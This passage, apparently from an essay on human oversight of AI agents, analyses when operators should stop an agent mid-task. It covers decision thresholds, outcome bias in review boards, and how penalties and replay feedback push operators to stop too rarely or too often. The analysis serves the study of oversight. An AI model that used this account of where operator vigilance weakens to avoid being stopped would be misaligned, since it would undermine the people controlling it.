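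The insurer can still learn from the result. Three of 21 stops have now jammed the payment system, which raises the risk threshold for stopping mid-transfer to about 1.1%. Because the agent routinely makes a copy, the risk from overwriting is probably lower than anyone thought, although 200 clean replays alone would show only that it is below about 1.5%. The insurer can display the copy on the operator's screen and add a pause button. An operator who sees the copy in the same situation might then rightly let the agent continue.

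None of this changes the verdict on the operator. The reviewers should reopen it only if the sealed material shows something new about what the operator knew or did. For example, it might contain a message sent at 14:05 in which the operator told a friend, "I hit the wrong button." The override would then have been an accident, even if the reviewers had found good reasons for it. The reviewers would have to record the new fact and explain why it matters.

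Keeping both verdicts also lets a board measure its own bias. If it reviews 60 overrides in a year and wants to change ten verdicts after seeing the outcomes, it can check how many of those changes rest on new facts about the operator. If most don't, and nearly all ten changes go against operators whose overrides ended badly, the board has outcome bias.

### What operators learn from the verdicts

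Operators notice which overrides get people into trouble, and they adjust. Suppose a manager takes U points from an operator's record for each unneeded stop and M points for each harm that the operator could have stopped. An operator who wants to lose as few points as possible will stop the AI when pM is greater than (1 − p)U, which is to say when

p > U/(U + M).

This is the operator's personal threshold. To bring it to 0.5%, the manager has to treat a harm as 199 times as bad as an unneeded stop. Few managers would choose such a ratio by instinct. Counting one point for an unneeded stop and 20 for a harm puts the threshold at 4.8%, even though that ratio may sound severe enough.

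The earlier example of 10,000 situations, 9,000 with a 0.1% chance of harm and 1,000 with a 2% chance, shows what this does. At the same costs as before, the average losses are:

| Points lost for an unneeded stop | Points lost for a harm | Personal threshold | Situations in which the operator stops the AI | Loss to the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 199 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 14,000 |
| 1 | 20 | 4.8% | 0 | 29,000 |
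| 0 | Any number | 0% | 10,000 | 50,000 |

In the middle row, the manager punishes unneeded stops just enough that the operator never stops the AI, even in the 20 cases where doing so would have prevented harm. Managers who cut people's bonuses for going against an AI, as in the experiment described earlier, also discourage operators from stopping it. In the last row, the manager considers only harm, so the operator has no reason ever to let the AI work.

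Praise for "successful" stops can do as much damage, because it also rewards operators for stopping the AI regardless of the risk. Praising only the stops that a simulation shows were needed avoids this, but it would also reward a driver who hit the brake by accident while looking at a phone, and teach colleagues that luck matters more than attention.

The ratio of 199 to 1 sets the right threshold in theory, but it treats people badly. An operator who makes every decision correctly will still let about nine harms through in those 10,000 situations and lose 1,791 points for them, while a luckier colleague might lose half as many. Many people would also fear losing 199 points at once more than the expected loss warrants, and would stop the AI too often to avoid it. Judging each sampled decision by whether it was justified sets the same threshold without punishing bad luck. But it gives operators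 a reason to write "looked dangerous" after every stop, so reviewers have to check these accounts against the screen recordings.

Even without rewards or penalties, operators may drift away from the right threshold. Someone who stops an agent whenever the risk of harm is 2%, and then sees replays of what the agent would have done, will learn about 98 times out of 100 that it would have done no harm. Each of these results may make the next warning feel a little safer, as the near misses did for Dillon and Tinsley's participants. Operators need this feedback to improve, but they should see it as totals over many stops. "Two of your last 100 stops prevented a serious loss, and one in 200 would have been enough to justify them" is more useful than 98 separate messages that the agent would have done no harm.
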